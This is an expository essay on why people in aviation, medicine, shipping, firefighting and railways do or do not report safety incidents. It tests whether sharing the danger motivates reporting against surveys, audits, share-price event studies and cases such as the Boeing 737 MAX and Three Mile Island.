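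Fear of punishment is common too, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two British groups. Specific users were six times as likely as Open users to have reported something, even though about 43% of them named this fear as an obstacle. They had more training, flew more often and mostly used drones for work.

A third explanation is that drone users don't think of themselves as part of aviation. In interviews, people in the industry told the UK Civil Aviation Authority that users don't consider themselves aviators, mainly because they carry no passengers or cargo. Many see the drone as a tool for another job. Some commercial operators worry that competitors will use their reports against them or that insurers will raise their premiums. Others bend their own written procedures and keep quiet about incidents to hide it.

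One organisation that assesses drone pilots said that the pilots do not see a crash as serious because no one is hurt, and compared them to a builder who does not report a dropped hammer. The pilots may be right if the drone falls in an empty field, because the crash does little harm and there is not much to warn others about. Shared fate becomes relevant only when the drone endangers somebody else, such as the pilot of a crop sprayer. Counts that mix the two kinds of incident cannot show how much the operator's own safety matters.

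For *Safety Occurrence Reporting amongst New Zealand Uncrewed Aircraft Users*, Walton and Henderson (2023) surveyed 92 drone users, 45 of whom described what they had done about 427 individual incidents since 2015. The incidents included injuries, loss of control, drones that flew away and encounters with crewed aircraft. Users left 86% of the incidents unreported, even within their own organisations, and told the regulator about fewer than 3%. A few users who had many incidents and reported none raised the 86% figure, and the average user reported 29% of their incidents.

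The most common reason for not reporting was that the incident had not seemed serious enough. Professionals reported a larger share of their incidents than hobbyists did, and people who had taken a course or passed a flight test reported a larger share than those who had not. The number of hours flown in the past year made no significant difference. Training may have taught people to report, or conscientious people may be more likely to take training. New Zealand had no confidential scheme like the ASRS, and most users had no legal duty to report, so a lack of danger is only one of several possible reasons they did not report. The sample was small and came mostly from social media.

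Drone operators report far less than airline pilots, but this is weak evidence that sharing the danger motivates people to report. Drone operators also fly less and know less about the reporting schemes, and their flights often pose less risk to anyone. Training and professional habits seem to make a large difference even when the danger to the operator stays the same.

### Experiments on remote pilots' risk-taking

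Hing and Oh (2009), in *Development of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Piloting System with Integrated Motion Cueing*, described a moving control station of the kind Joslin discussed, meant for training and evaluating drone pilots. If remote pilots do fly more gently in such a station, it may be because feeling the aircraft's movements gives them more information about how hard they are turning it, and not necessarily because they sense danger.

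In other experiments, the pilot's danger stays the same. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), volunteers landed a drone with and without an automated assistant. As they came to trust the assistant, they flew faster and descended more aggressively, and some described themselves as reckless. Their average landing error grew from 8 to 11 centimetres, and four of the five failed landings with the assistant came in the last four attempts. Without the assistant, they improved with practice. Nobody was ever aboard the drone, so the extra risk-taking probably came from overconfidence in the assistant.

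*Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions* (Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues, 2017) compared video game players, private pilots and professional pilots. Sixty people made 21 decisions during a simulated cargo flight, at three levels of danger to the flight. The researchers measured how accurate the decisions were and how confident people felt about them. Because the flight was simulated, the participants themselves were safe.

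All of this work concerns how carefully or well people fly. An experiment on reporting would have to put people through a near miss that nobody else saw, tell some of them they would be aboard the next flight, and count how many in each group warned the next crew.

### Pilots who hide illness

Airline pilots need a medical certificate to fly, and to get one they have to disclose illnesses, medicines and visits to doctors. A pilot who reports depression or a heart problem may lose months of work or a whole career. A pilot who hides such an illness risks her own life as well as her passengers' lives, so shared fate should encourage her to disclose it.

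Many pilots stay silent about their health anyway. Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 3,765 pilots for *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss* (2022). About 56% said they had avoided medical care in some way for fear of losing their medical certificate, and about 27% had withheld or misrepresented information on a health questionnaire. People with something to hide may have been more likely to answer an anonymous survey, and many of the conditions were probably minor, but this is still a lot of concealment by people who would be aboard if something went wrong.

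Hiding a medical condition makes sense if one compares the sums involved. Suppose the condition adds one in a million to a pilot's chance of dying in a crash over the next year. She valued her life at $13 million in the earlier example, so avoiding that risk is worth $13 to her, while her career may be worth millions. An airliner also carries a second pilot who can land it if she collapses. If she reported the condition, ASRS immunity would not let her keep flying.

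A sick pilot could get treatment without reporting the illness, but many avoid doctors altogether because they fear a medical record might expose them and end their careers.

The crash of Germanwings Flight 9525 in March 2015 is the best-known case of a pilot concealing an illness. The co-pilot, who had hidden a mental illness from the airline, deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps and killed all 150 people aboard. French investigators thought he had probably kept quiet for fear of losing his right to fly, and pointed to the lack of insurance against the resulting loss of income. Because he intended to die, his case is poor evidence about whether danger motivates people to report. But the investigators' explanation for his earlier silence would apply equally well to pilots who are not suicidal.

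### Airline reporting schemes that lapsed

ATSAP was modelled on the Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs) that US airlines run for their own employees. Each ASAP depends on an agreement between the airline, the FAA and usually a union that employees will not be punished for honest mistakes. Between about 2006 and 2008, the pilots' programmes lapsed at several large airlines, including Delta, Comair and American, after the unions lost confidence in that protection. American's programme, which had run since 1994, ended in October 2008 after the union and the company could not agree on how far a report should protect a pilot from company discipline.

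Pilots were in as much danger after a programme ended as before. Their unions' estimate of how much a report might harm them had changed, and the unions let the programmes go even though their own members would be in the cockpit if the airline missed a warning. Bodily danger was therefore not enough to keep people reporting, or the unions would have accepted almost any terms to preserve the programmes.

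The lapses are weaker evidence about individual pilots, because union leaders made the decision. Some did so during bitter disputes over pay and mergers, and threatening to withdraw from a safety programme gave them leverage. Pilots could also still report to NASA, so a pilot at American who misread a chart that winter could warn other crews, although her airline had lost its most direct way of learning about the mistake.

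## Reporting by hospital staff and other workers

Hospitals have copied aviation's reporting schemes, but hospital staff, unlike pilots, are almost never in danger from their own mistakes. If personal danger is the main reason pilots report, hospital staff should report only a small share of the failures they know about. Many do report little, but they also tend to have weaker protection from punishment, which could explain this equally well. Workers who are harmed by the failures themselves provide a better test of whether personal danger motivates reporting.

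### Explanations for silence in medicine

In *On error management*, Helmreich (2000) attributed aviation's lead over medicine largely to the visibility of crashes. An air crash can kill many people at once and leads to an exhaustive public investigation. A medical error usually harms one patient, and hospitals had no standard way to investigate it or pass on the lessons. Helmreich recommended that medicine adopt non-punitive reporting, but did not mention that pilots share their passengers' danger.

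His surveys also suggest that pilots underrate that danger. Most of the 30,000 pilots he cites believed they made decisions as well in an emergency as in normal conditions and performed well when tired. A pilot who feels invulnerable has less reason to report for her own sake than the pilot in the earlier worked example.

The same issue of the *BMJ* carried *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, a review by two anaesthetists, Barach and Small. They examined 25 reporting systems outside medicine, interviewed directors of such systems, and listed what encourages and discourages reporting. The table condenses their entries for individuals and organisations.

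| | Deters individuals | Encourages individuals | Deters organisations | Encourages organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Reprisals, lack of trust | Confidentiality, immunity | Lawsuits, bad publicity | Confidentiality, immunity |
| Cultural | Code of silence, getting colleagues into trouble, extra work | Integrity, concern for others, relief at telling | Not wanting to know | Leading the field in safety |
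| Regulatory | Malpractice claims, losing a licence | Protection, obeying the rules | Belief that outsiders don't understand | Fear of censure |
| Financial | Losing a job or reputation | Savings from safety | Lost revenue and contracts | A better reputation |

Most of what deters individuals from reporting belongs in c, the cost of disclosure, and their professional values belong in m. Lost revenue is part of g if it follows from disclosure. The list does not include a reporter's fear of being the next victim. Barach and Small did recognise shared fate between firms, crediting the nuclear industry's dread of another accident with overcoming objections to near-miss reporting. For pilots, they called limited immunity "a powerful incentive to report".

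Kapur, Parand and colleagues (2015), in *Aviation and healthcare*, noted that fatal crashes usually kill the crew, while caring for patients very rarely kills staff. But they did not use that difference to explain why doctors keep near misses to themselves. They blamed pride, fear of blame and lawsuits, lack of time, heavy workloads and doubt that anything useful would follow. They also said that a confidential scheme for surgeons, modelled on a British aviation one, worked well. (Kapur sat on its advisory committee.)

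Three reviews overlooked bodily danger as a motive, but this is only weak evidence against it. The reviews were meant to help improve hospitals, and no hospital can make its surgeons share the patient's fate. Surveys can miss the motive too, because a nurse who doesn't file a report may say that she was busy but is unlikely to mention that she was in no danger herself.

### How much hospital staff report

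Barach and Small (2000) wrote that between 50% and 96% of adverse events, in which medical care harms a patient, go unreported. This range is the most familiar figure for underreporting and one of the vaguest. They cited three earlier works for it, one of them about harm from drugs. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* (Anderson, Stephens and colleagues, 2024) gave the same range.

Federal auditors have since produced better numbers. The Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS OIG) identified cases of harm among hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older Americans, and checked whether the hospitals had recorded them. In 2012, HHS OIG reported in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* that incident reporting systems had captured 14% of the events. Staff had not considered 61% of all the events reportable.

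The auditors repeated the exercise for patients discharged in October 2018. Of 266 harmful events, 49% were missing from the hospitals' systems and it was unclear whether another 16% had been recorded, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals had definitely recorded the remaining 35% or so. The newer audit also counted events that hospitals had found through other kinds of surveillance, so staff may not have become much more willing to report.

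In 46% of the harm events that hospitals missed, staff had not considered what happened to be harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes this largely to narrow definitions of harm. These cases are weak evidence about willingness to report, since a nurse who thinks a complication is normal sees nothing to report.

Hospitals' reports to outsiders are more revealing. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that 15 of 94 recorded events met federal or state requirements for external reporting, and hospitals had reported only five of those 15. The sample is tiny, but the hospitals knew about these events and had a duty to disclose them.

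Staff surveys come closer to measuring the share of known incidents that people report. *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents' experience with and barriers to incident reporting* (Kurihara, Watari and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 5,810 doctors in their first two years of hospital training. In the previous year, 76.5% had encountered at least one safety incident and 46.9% had filed a report. Of those who had encountered an incident, about 59% had filed at least one report.

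The doctors' most common complaint was the time it took to report, which 45% mentioned. A third didn't know which incidents to report, and only 6% feared punishment. That last figure may be too low, because the doctors filled in the questionnaire after an exam and the directors of their training programmes collected the forms.

Operating-room nurses in China reported less and were more afraid. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, surveyed 2,200 of them at a two-campus hospital. Over 12 months, 1,551 had seen a near miss, most often a mismatch in the count of instruments, sponges or needles. Of these nurses, 478 (30.8%) had formally reported one.

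The share of near misses that reached the hospital's system was probably lower still, because most of these nurses had seen several. The survey recorded numbers only in bands, such as two to five, but the midpoints suggest that nurses reported roughly a fifth of what they saw. However, several nurses may have seen the same event and left one of them to report it.

Fear of blame deterred 63% of the Chinese nurses from reporting, lack of time deterred 57%, and fear of damaging working relationships deterred 56%. Yet 65% agreed that reporting near misses prevents future harm, so many who did not report presumably believed that a report would do some good. Nurses who found the reporting system easy and useful were considerably more likely to have used it. Using the system may instead have led them to see it that way, since filing a report teaches people how it works. Another limitation is that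 all the answers came from one questionnaire.

Only 23% of the nurses said they got feedback after reporting. Without feedback, staff can't tell whether a report makes a recurrence less likely. Helmreich described an eight-year-old boy who died during ear surgery. Nurses had seen the anaesthetist nodding off but were too afraid of a confrontation to speak to him. The hospital had already received reports about the anaesthetist's behaviour and failed to act on them.

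Feedback can also change how much doctors report. Anderson and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which a physician replied to each doctor's report within a week and explained what the hospital had done about it. Doctors' share of all incident reports doubled. Their errors put them in no more danger than before, just as controllers were no less safe when ATSAP began. The doubling does not show that doctors came to report most of what they knew, because their share had been very low.

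Anderson and colleagues surveyed surgeons in Kentucky, and 67% of respondents said that a report felt like an accusation against a person rather than an account of a problem. Only 39 of the 116 surgeons invited replied, so the exact percentage is unreliable, but the complaint matches the Chinese nurses' fear of blame.

None of these rates proves that pilots are more forthcoming. Observers from Helmreich's project counted an average of two errors per flight on more than 3,500 airline flights. If crews still err at that rate, they make about 20 million errors a year on the roughly ten million flights that US airlines operate. NASA receives about 56,000 reports a year from airline and air taxi pilots, or about one for every 350 errors. This figure isn't directly comparable with the hospital rates, because many of the errors were minor, such as running through a checklist from memory, and pilots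 report others to their airlines. But it does show that many errors can go unreported even when pilots file a large number of reports.

### Needlestick injuries

A surgeon who pricks herself with a used needle may catch HIV or hepatitis from the patient. She also decides whether to report the accident. Patient Care Online's *Needles Sticky Issue For Surgical Residents* (2007) describes how Martin Makary of Johns Hopkins Hospital and colleagues surveyed surgeons in training at 17 American medical centres. Of the 699 who responded (95% of those asked), 582 had injured themselves with a needle during training.

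The trainees did not report 297 of their 578 most recent injuries (51%) to the hospital's employee health service. The most common reason was lack of time, given for 42% of the unreported injuries. According to UPI's *Surgeons fail to report accidents* (2007), they also feared for their careers and did not want to lose face among their peers. Staff give much the same reasons for not reporting harm to patients. When someone else knew about an unreported injury, it was most often the senior surgeon.

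Trainees were much more likely to report an injury when it put them in greater physical danger, though even then they left some unreported. In 91 of the injuries, the patient had a history of HIV, hepatitis B or C, or injecting drugs. Trainees reported 84% of those injuries and about 42% of the rest.

An illustrative calculation shows why. The chance of catching HIV from a needle used on an infected patient is roughly 1 in 300. Suppose infection would cost the surgeon the equivalent of $1 million. Her expected loss is then about $3,300, and prompt treatment can remove most of it. If she doesn't know whether the patient has HIV, and one patient in 300 does, her expected loss falls to about $11. Leaving an operating theatre to fill in forms could easily cost her more than $11 in time and irritation, but not $3,300. (The example ignores hepatitis.)

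This is good evidence that people respond to their own danger, although it may overstate the effect. Colleagues who know that the patient is infected may press a trainee to report. A needlestick report also gets the reporter tests and treatment after an accident that has already happened, so it is closer to a private fix than to a warning like a pilot's report about a confusing chart. If half of these injuries go unreported even when reporting brings treatment, danger alone is unlikely to persuade many people to file a report that mostly helps others.

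Later studies, mostly smaller, found similar underreporting elsewhere. *Incidence, Knowledge, Attitude and Practice Toward Needle Stick Injury*, a survey of health workers in the Saudi city of Abha, found that more than half of needlestick injuries over a year went unreported. *Occupational Exposure Incidents Among Nursing Students* (2026) cites another Saudi study, in which only 22.6% of injured nursing students had reported the injury. The others did not report mainly because of fear and concern. The students were presumably also afraid of infection, but that did not lead most of them to report.

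### Seafarers

Seafarers are more like pilots than surgeons are, because a crew can die when its ship sinks. Their work is dangerous even when the ship stays afloat. Between 2003 and 2012, British seafarers died in accidents at 21 times the rate of the general workforce, according to *Injury and Return to Work Among Maritime Workers in British Columbia, Canada*.

Many accidents at sea are never reported to the authorities. Hassel (2010), in *Underreporting of maritime accidents to vessel accident databases*, compared a commercial database with the records of several national authorities for 2005 to 2009. If two lists are independent, the share of accidents on one that also appear on the other estimates how complete the other is. In later work with two colleagues, Hassel estimated that the Danish, Norwegian and Swedish authorities received reports of between 13% and 94% of accidents to ships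 under their flags. That range is too wide for a single percentage to describe the industry, but the lower end would be a poor reporting rate even by hospital standards.

These figures reflect reporting by shipping companies more than by crews. A sailor may want the authorities to know about a fire on board, but the captain or the company usually makes the official report. Lloyd's List's *Increase in incidents of deaths at sea* explains that a company may prefer not to report even a death, because doing so can make the ship harder to charter, raise insurance premiums and damage the company's reputation. The people who face these consequences may work in an office ashore.

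Injured seafarers have their own reasons not to report accidents. *Occupational accidents in the Danish merchant fleet and the nationality of seafarers* found that Western Europeans had a significantly higher rate of reported accidents in 2010–2012 than crew members of other nationalities. The groups may have done different jobs on board, but Western Europeans are unlikely to have been more accident-prone. It is more likely that seafarers with less secure contracts hid more of their injuries. That would fit the findings of *Occupational Health and Safety in the Turkish Fisheries and Aquaculture*, which attributes unreported injuries partly to workers' fear of losing their jobs and partly to employers who conceal them.

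### Firefighters and railway staff

Firefighters also risk their lives at work, and some report near misses to strangers. The International Association of Fire Chiefs opened a national near-miss scheme in August 2005, after a trial in 38 US fire departments. It modelled the scheme on the ASRS, including its promise of confidentiality. Each week the scheme publishes a report alongside similar cases from earlier years, and departments use these in training.

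A firefighter could always warn her own crew about a weak roof or a faulty air supply. The scheme gives her an easy way to warn departments hundreds of miles away as well. Her exposure share in an accident there is practically zero, so she probably reports out of concern for other firefighters. Working in the same kind of danger may have strengthened that concern.

Still, about 80% of the near misses reported to the scheme happened while firefighters were following established procedures. Either most near misses happen that way, or firefighters who broke the rules are less willing to report, even when promised confidentiality. The scheme has no comparison group of firefighters who face no danger, so it cannot show how many would report if they were not at risk themselves.

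Train drivers have shared their passengers' danger since the first railways, but British rail staff had no confidential reporting scheme until 1996, when researchers at the University of Strathclyde started one with ScotRail. The scheme became national in 2000, after two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London in October 1999, killing 31 people, including both drivers. One driver had passed a red signal. Other drivers had done the same at that signal eight times in the previous six years, and the company that ran the track knew about those incidents but had not fixed the problem. Confidential reporting would not have helped much there, because the people who could act on the information already had it.

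In the United States, NASA runs a confidential reporting scheme for railway staff, but the large freight railways long stayed out of it. They promised to join after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed and burned in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. By January 2024 only Norfolk Southern, whose train it was, had signed up, with a trial for about 1,000 workers. The main obstacle was that the railways wanted to keep the power to punish some of the workers who reported, and the unions objected. As in the airline disputes, the unions kept objecting even though their own members were in danger.

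## What crashes cost airlines and aircraft makers

Airlines and aircraft makers share their passengers' fate only financially. Most economic studies of share prices after crashes have found that airlines lose surprisingly little, though many people assume that a crash frightens customers away and might ruin the airline. Losses that large would give airlines and aircraft makers a strong reason to prevent a recurrence by any means, including a report.

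### How an event study works

A share price depends on what investors expect a company to earn, so a crash that will cost an airline money should lower the price as soon as the news breaks. But share prices also move every day for other reasons. In an event study, researchers estimate how much the price would have changed without the event and subtract that from the actual change. They call the difference the abnormal return and add up the abnormal returns over several days to get the total effect.

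Suppose an airline's shares usually move one and a half times as far as the market. On the first trading day after a crash, the market falls by 1% and the airline's shares fall by 4.5%. Investors would have expected a fall of 1.5% anyway, so the abnormal return is −3%. If the airline was worth $10 billion, the crash has cost its owners about $300 million.

A fall in an airline's share price after one crash proves little, because the airline may have had other bad news that day. Averaging over dozens of crashes cancels out most of the unrelated news. This method suits the question of shared fate because the share price should fall only by the loss owners will bear after insurers have paid. However, it works only for publicly traded airlines, and investors can overreact. *The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation Disasters* (Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues) cites an estimate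 that the stock market as a whole loses more than $60 billion after an air disaster, although the actual damage is at most $1 billion. Prices start to recover within two days.

### Losses at the airline that crashed

Insurers pay most of the direct costs of an accident, but an airline cannot insure itself against passengers who book with someone else. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) examined whether accidents reduce demand. They found little or no fall in demand after accidents before 1978, when the US government still controlled fares and routes, and only weak signs of a fall after later ones. The airlines' share prices did fall, but the loss was very small compared with the accident's total harm to society.

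Moses and Savage's *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* gives the average loss in that study as $4.5 million, or roughly $13 million in today's money. In the earlier example of a crash that does $1 billion of harm, an airline that lost $13 million would have an exposure share of 1.3%, the same as the pilot's. This comparison is crude, since airlines are much bigger now and the average covers accidents of very different sizes. But it suggests that, once the insurers have paid, an airline's owners may have no more at stake in a crash than the pilot does.

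The loss also depends on who was to blame. The Cato Institute's *The Flight from Equity* (1988) describes a study, published the following year, in which the economists Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney examined 56 fatal crashes of US airliners between 1964 and 1979. After the 31 crashes caused by pilot error, the airline lost an average of 2.4% of its share value, or $7.3 million. After the other 25, its share price did not react, which suggests that insurers covered nearly all of the direct costs. Mitchell and Maloney attributed about a third of the loss in the pilot-error cases to higher insurance premiums and the rest to lost business and goodwill.

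If investors punish an airline only when they think it was at fault, disclosing its own mistakes is expensive. Disclosing evidence against a controller, an airport or an aircraft maker costs it much less, and could even help it. The airline therefore has a financial reason to report others' mistakes more readily than its own.

Later researchers found somewhat larger but still modest losses. Akyildirim and colleagues cite a study of 138 disasters involving US airlines between 1962 and 2003, in which the airline's shares fell an average of 2.8% within one trading day. They also cite a study of 783 accidents and incidents at US airlines, of which only 2% to 3%, or about 20, were serious enough to hurt the airline financially. The rest, including the near misses that incident reporting depends on, cost the owners almost nothing.

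Akyildirim and colleagues examined 610 incidents from 1995 to 2019, in which 12,692 people died, focusing on volatility, or how sharply a share price moves up and down. Volatility jumped in the first ten days, more so after deadlier incidents, and returned to normal within 60 days. This does not prove that the airlines had recovered, because a share price can stabilize at a lower level. In the months after a disaster, African, European and North American airlines trailed the market by between 6% and 10%. The crash may explain only part of that gap, since fuel prices and many other factors can change an airline's value over several months.

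A few airlines do suffer severely. Malaysia Airlines lost two airliners within five months in 2014, one over the Indian Ocean and one to a missile over Ukraine, and the government then nationalised the company. The airline was already losing money before the first disaster.

Fines add little to these losses. *Public and Private Safety Enforcement in the Air Transportation Industry* (Funari, 2011) found that most FAA penalties against airlines between 1990 and 2006 were under $10,000. Airlines' share prices did not change significantly when the FAA announced a penalty, even one over $1 million. Lawsuits seemed to matter more. Ten extra suits against an average airline in one quarter were associated with 0.5 to 1 fewer injuries later, although the accident that led to the suits may also have made the airline more careful.

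### Losses and gains at rival airlines

After a crash, frightened passengers may stop flying, which hurts every airline, or switch to a rival, which helps that rival. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, separated the two effects by measuring how far each rival's routes overlapped with those of the airline that crashed. A rival with no routes in common can't pick up that airline's passengers, so any fall in its share price reflects fear of flying. If the share prices of rivals with a large overlap do better, the difference reflects switching. Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both effects.

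The number of deaths seems to determine which effect is larger. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that rivals' shares fell after large disasters but rose somewhat after accidents with few deaths. Airline size may matter too. According to *Mutual forbearance representativeness heuristic and airline safety*, when a large US airline had a crash between 1984 and 1997, its passengers did not switch to other large airlines, but small airlines lost passengers.

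Shared fate therefore extends across the airline industry only after disasters. It gives an airline some reason to warn its rivals about a fault that could kill hundreds of people. But if a fault might injure only a few, the airline could profit from a rival's accident. None of these studies suggests that an airline has ever withheld a warning for that reason, and many airlines share their reports through a national database that rivals can read.

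### Losses at aircraft and engine makers

The engineers who design an airliner do not ride on each flight, but their employer sells the same design to airlines worldwide, so a single fault can threaten the company's whole business. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, studied 76 crashes between 1966 and 1981. In the 19 where the manufacturer appeared to be at fault, it lost an average of $21.3 million, or about 3.8% of its share value.

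After a crash, investors judge aircraft makers by whether they were at fault, as they do airlines. Krieger and Chen (2015), in *Post-accident stock returns of aircraft manufacturers based on potential fault*, found that the maker's shares typically fell by about 0.5% after an accident. The shares kept falling for weeks if the maker might have been at fault, but recovered if nothing connected it to the cause. So a maker that knows its design was to blame can save money, at least for a while, by leaving the cause in doubt.

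Engine makers' shares seem to fall after a crash even when the makers are blameless. Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Aviation Disasters on Engine Manufacturers*, found that the shares fell by an average of 1.64% in one day and trailed the market by over 6.5% after six months. The one-day figure is more convincing, because General Electric and the other firms in the sample also sold many other products, any of which could have done badly over six months.

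### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing lost far more than any of these averages over the 737 MAX, and it still failed to disclose what it knew in time. It launched the aircraft in 2011 to compete with the fuel-efficient Airbus A320neo. *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) describes an extensive effort to cut costs and keep the programme on schedule. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. In its final form, MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the aircraft met the air.

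Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to move to the MAX after a short computer course, because simulator sessions would have taken time and cost airlines money. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft, so that promise alone could have cost Boeing $150 million.

A committee of the US House of Representatives and the Department of Justice later set out what Boeing had kept to itself:

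- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed that airline pilots would respond in about four seconds, and it did not tell the FAA about the test.
- In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who set the training rules agreed, because they believed MCAS worked only in rare high-speed conditions. Boeing had extended it to low speeds. The MAX's chief technical pilot noticed this in a simulator that November and told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators, but he did not correct what he had told them. (A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.)
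- In 2017 Boeing learned that an alert meant to tell pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. It planned to fix the alert in 2020, and did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Bali to Jakarta. The crew, joined in the cockpit by an off-duty pilot, cut power to the motor that was tilting the tail and landed safely. The captain recorded the wrong speed and altitude readings in the maintenance log but did not mention cutting the power, which had saved the aircraft. He had been in danger himself and reported the incident, but he could not name MCAS as the cause because Boeing had not told pilots it existed. The next morning the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

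Boeing described MCAS to airlines about two weeks later and began working on new software. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months.

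Some of the pilots who had to fly the MAX were more forthcoming. In November 2018 an American captain complained to the ASRS that the flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Other pilots reported that the nose had dipped unexpectedly after take-off. MCAS was probably not responsible, because they had the autopilot on and MCAS works only when it is off. The reports went into the ASRS database but did not lead anyone to ground the aircraft.

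In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it $18.6 billion, mostly from compensating airlines and building aircraft more slowly. A year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. That sum included $1.77 billion for airlines, so the two totals partly overlap. The chief executive lost his job but left with about $62 million in shares and pension.

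Telling the FAA everything in 2016 would have saved Boeing a great deal of money, but it might not have looked worthwhile at the time. Suppose a manager had put the chance of a $20 billion disaster at 1 in 1,000. The expected loss would have been $20 million, far less than the $150 million that disclosure might have cost on the Southwest order alone. Disclosure would have been worth that cost only if the manager had put the chance of disaster above about 1 in 130. Managers could have felt the same pressure without doing this calculation, because the cost of simulator training was immediate and easy to foresee, while a crash seemed unlikely and would probably be someone else's responsibility by the time it happened.

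Before the crashes, Boeing could have made MCAS compare both sensors, as it did afterward, without admitting anything. Its failure to do so suggests that few people there took the danger seriously. Financial shared fate cannot motivate people to report a danger they do not believe in.

That explanation is weaker for the months after Lion Air, when Boeing knew the fault could kill. But investors did not press it to do more. Boeing's shares fell about 7% on the day of the first crash, then recovered, and reached a record high on 1 March 2019, nine days before the second crash.

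### The door-plug blowout

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely and nobody died. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the plug were missing, and attention soon shifted from the airline to Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. Because no airline was to blame, the accident was a good opportunity to observe whether airlines share one another's fate.

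Manthey, Beyer and colleagues (2025), in *The "Blowout Effect"*, compared the shares of 19 aviation firms with the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 8 to 12 January. All nine airlines in the sample did worse than the index, by an average of 7.23%. Southwest lost the least, at 3.74%, while Alaska lost 9.31%. Manthey and colleagues concluded that airlines pay for their suppliers' mistakes, and put the loss across all 19 firms at $27 billion. (Boeing alone accounts for about $23 billion of that, judging by its value at the end of 2023.)

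The estimate of the airlines' losses is probably much too high, because Delta Air Lines cut its profit forecast on 12 January, the last day of the period. Air Freight News' *Delta Air walks back 2024 profit goal on higher costs, wages* (2024) reports that Delta blamed high costs and that its falling shares pulled down those of United and American. At the close on 11 January, four trading days after investors could first react to the blowout, Delta's shares were still up 5% for the year. Air Freight News' *Delta's earnings add more bad news for spiraling airline sector* (2024) reports that they then fell by about 9% and that an index of airline shares had its worst day in 19 months. Manthey and colleagues checked *The Wall Street Journal* for other relevant news and said they found none.

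Cró and colleagues studied the same event using 55 airlines from around the world and compared each with its own country's stock market. The table shows their results alongside the others.

| | Manthey and colleagues, 8–12 January | Cró and colleagues, 4–8 January | Cró and colleagues, 4–12 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | −14.87% | −5.95% | −10.95% |
| Airbus | +5.23% | +4.35% | +8.53% |
| Airlines, on average | −7.23% (nine US airlines) | −0.41% (55 airlines) | −1.35% (55 airlines) |

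Neither average for the 55 airlines is statistically different from zero. The shorter period ends before Delta's announcement, but it includes only one trading day after the blowout, so it could miss a slower reaction.

Alaska and United did suffer when the FAA grounded the MAX 9 for inspection. Together they canceled about 600 flights in the first weekend. Both were affected because they owned that model, and Boeing later compensated Alaska for its losses.

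Cró and colleagues also averaged the results of seven incidents aboard Boeing aircraft and one investigators' report, all from the first half of 2024. Airlines with a high proportion of Boeings in their fleets lost 1.47% over three days, while the others gained 1.15%. Low-cost airlines and those with poor safety ratings also lost. Nobody died in these incidents, so the results fit the earlier finding that small accidents do not frighten passengers away from flying in general. Airlines that fly the same type of aircraft share a fate, so they have a good reason to tell one another about its faults. Airbus gained from Boeing's troubles, so it had no such reason to help.

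### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear power companies came much closer to sharing a single fate. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

As with TWA Flight 514, another crew had already survived the mistake made at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the cooling water. Their reactor was undamaged because it was running at only 9% of full power. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

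The Three Mile Island accident also harmed companies that had nothing to do with it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, temporarily shut down other Babcock & Wilcox plants, stopped issuing new operating licences for months and imposed expensive new rules on the whole industry. The companies expected that a second accident could close the industry, and in December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote a 1994 history of INPO, called its members "hostages of each other".

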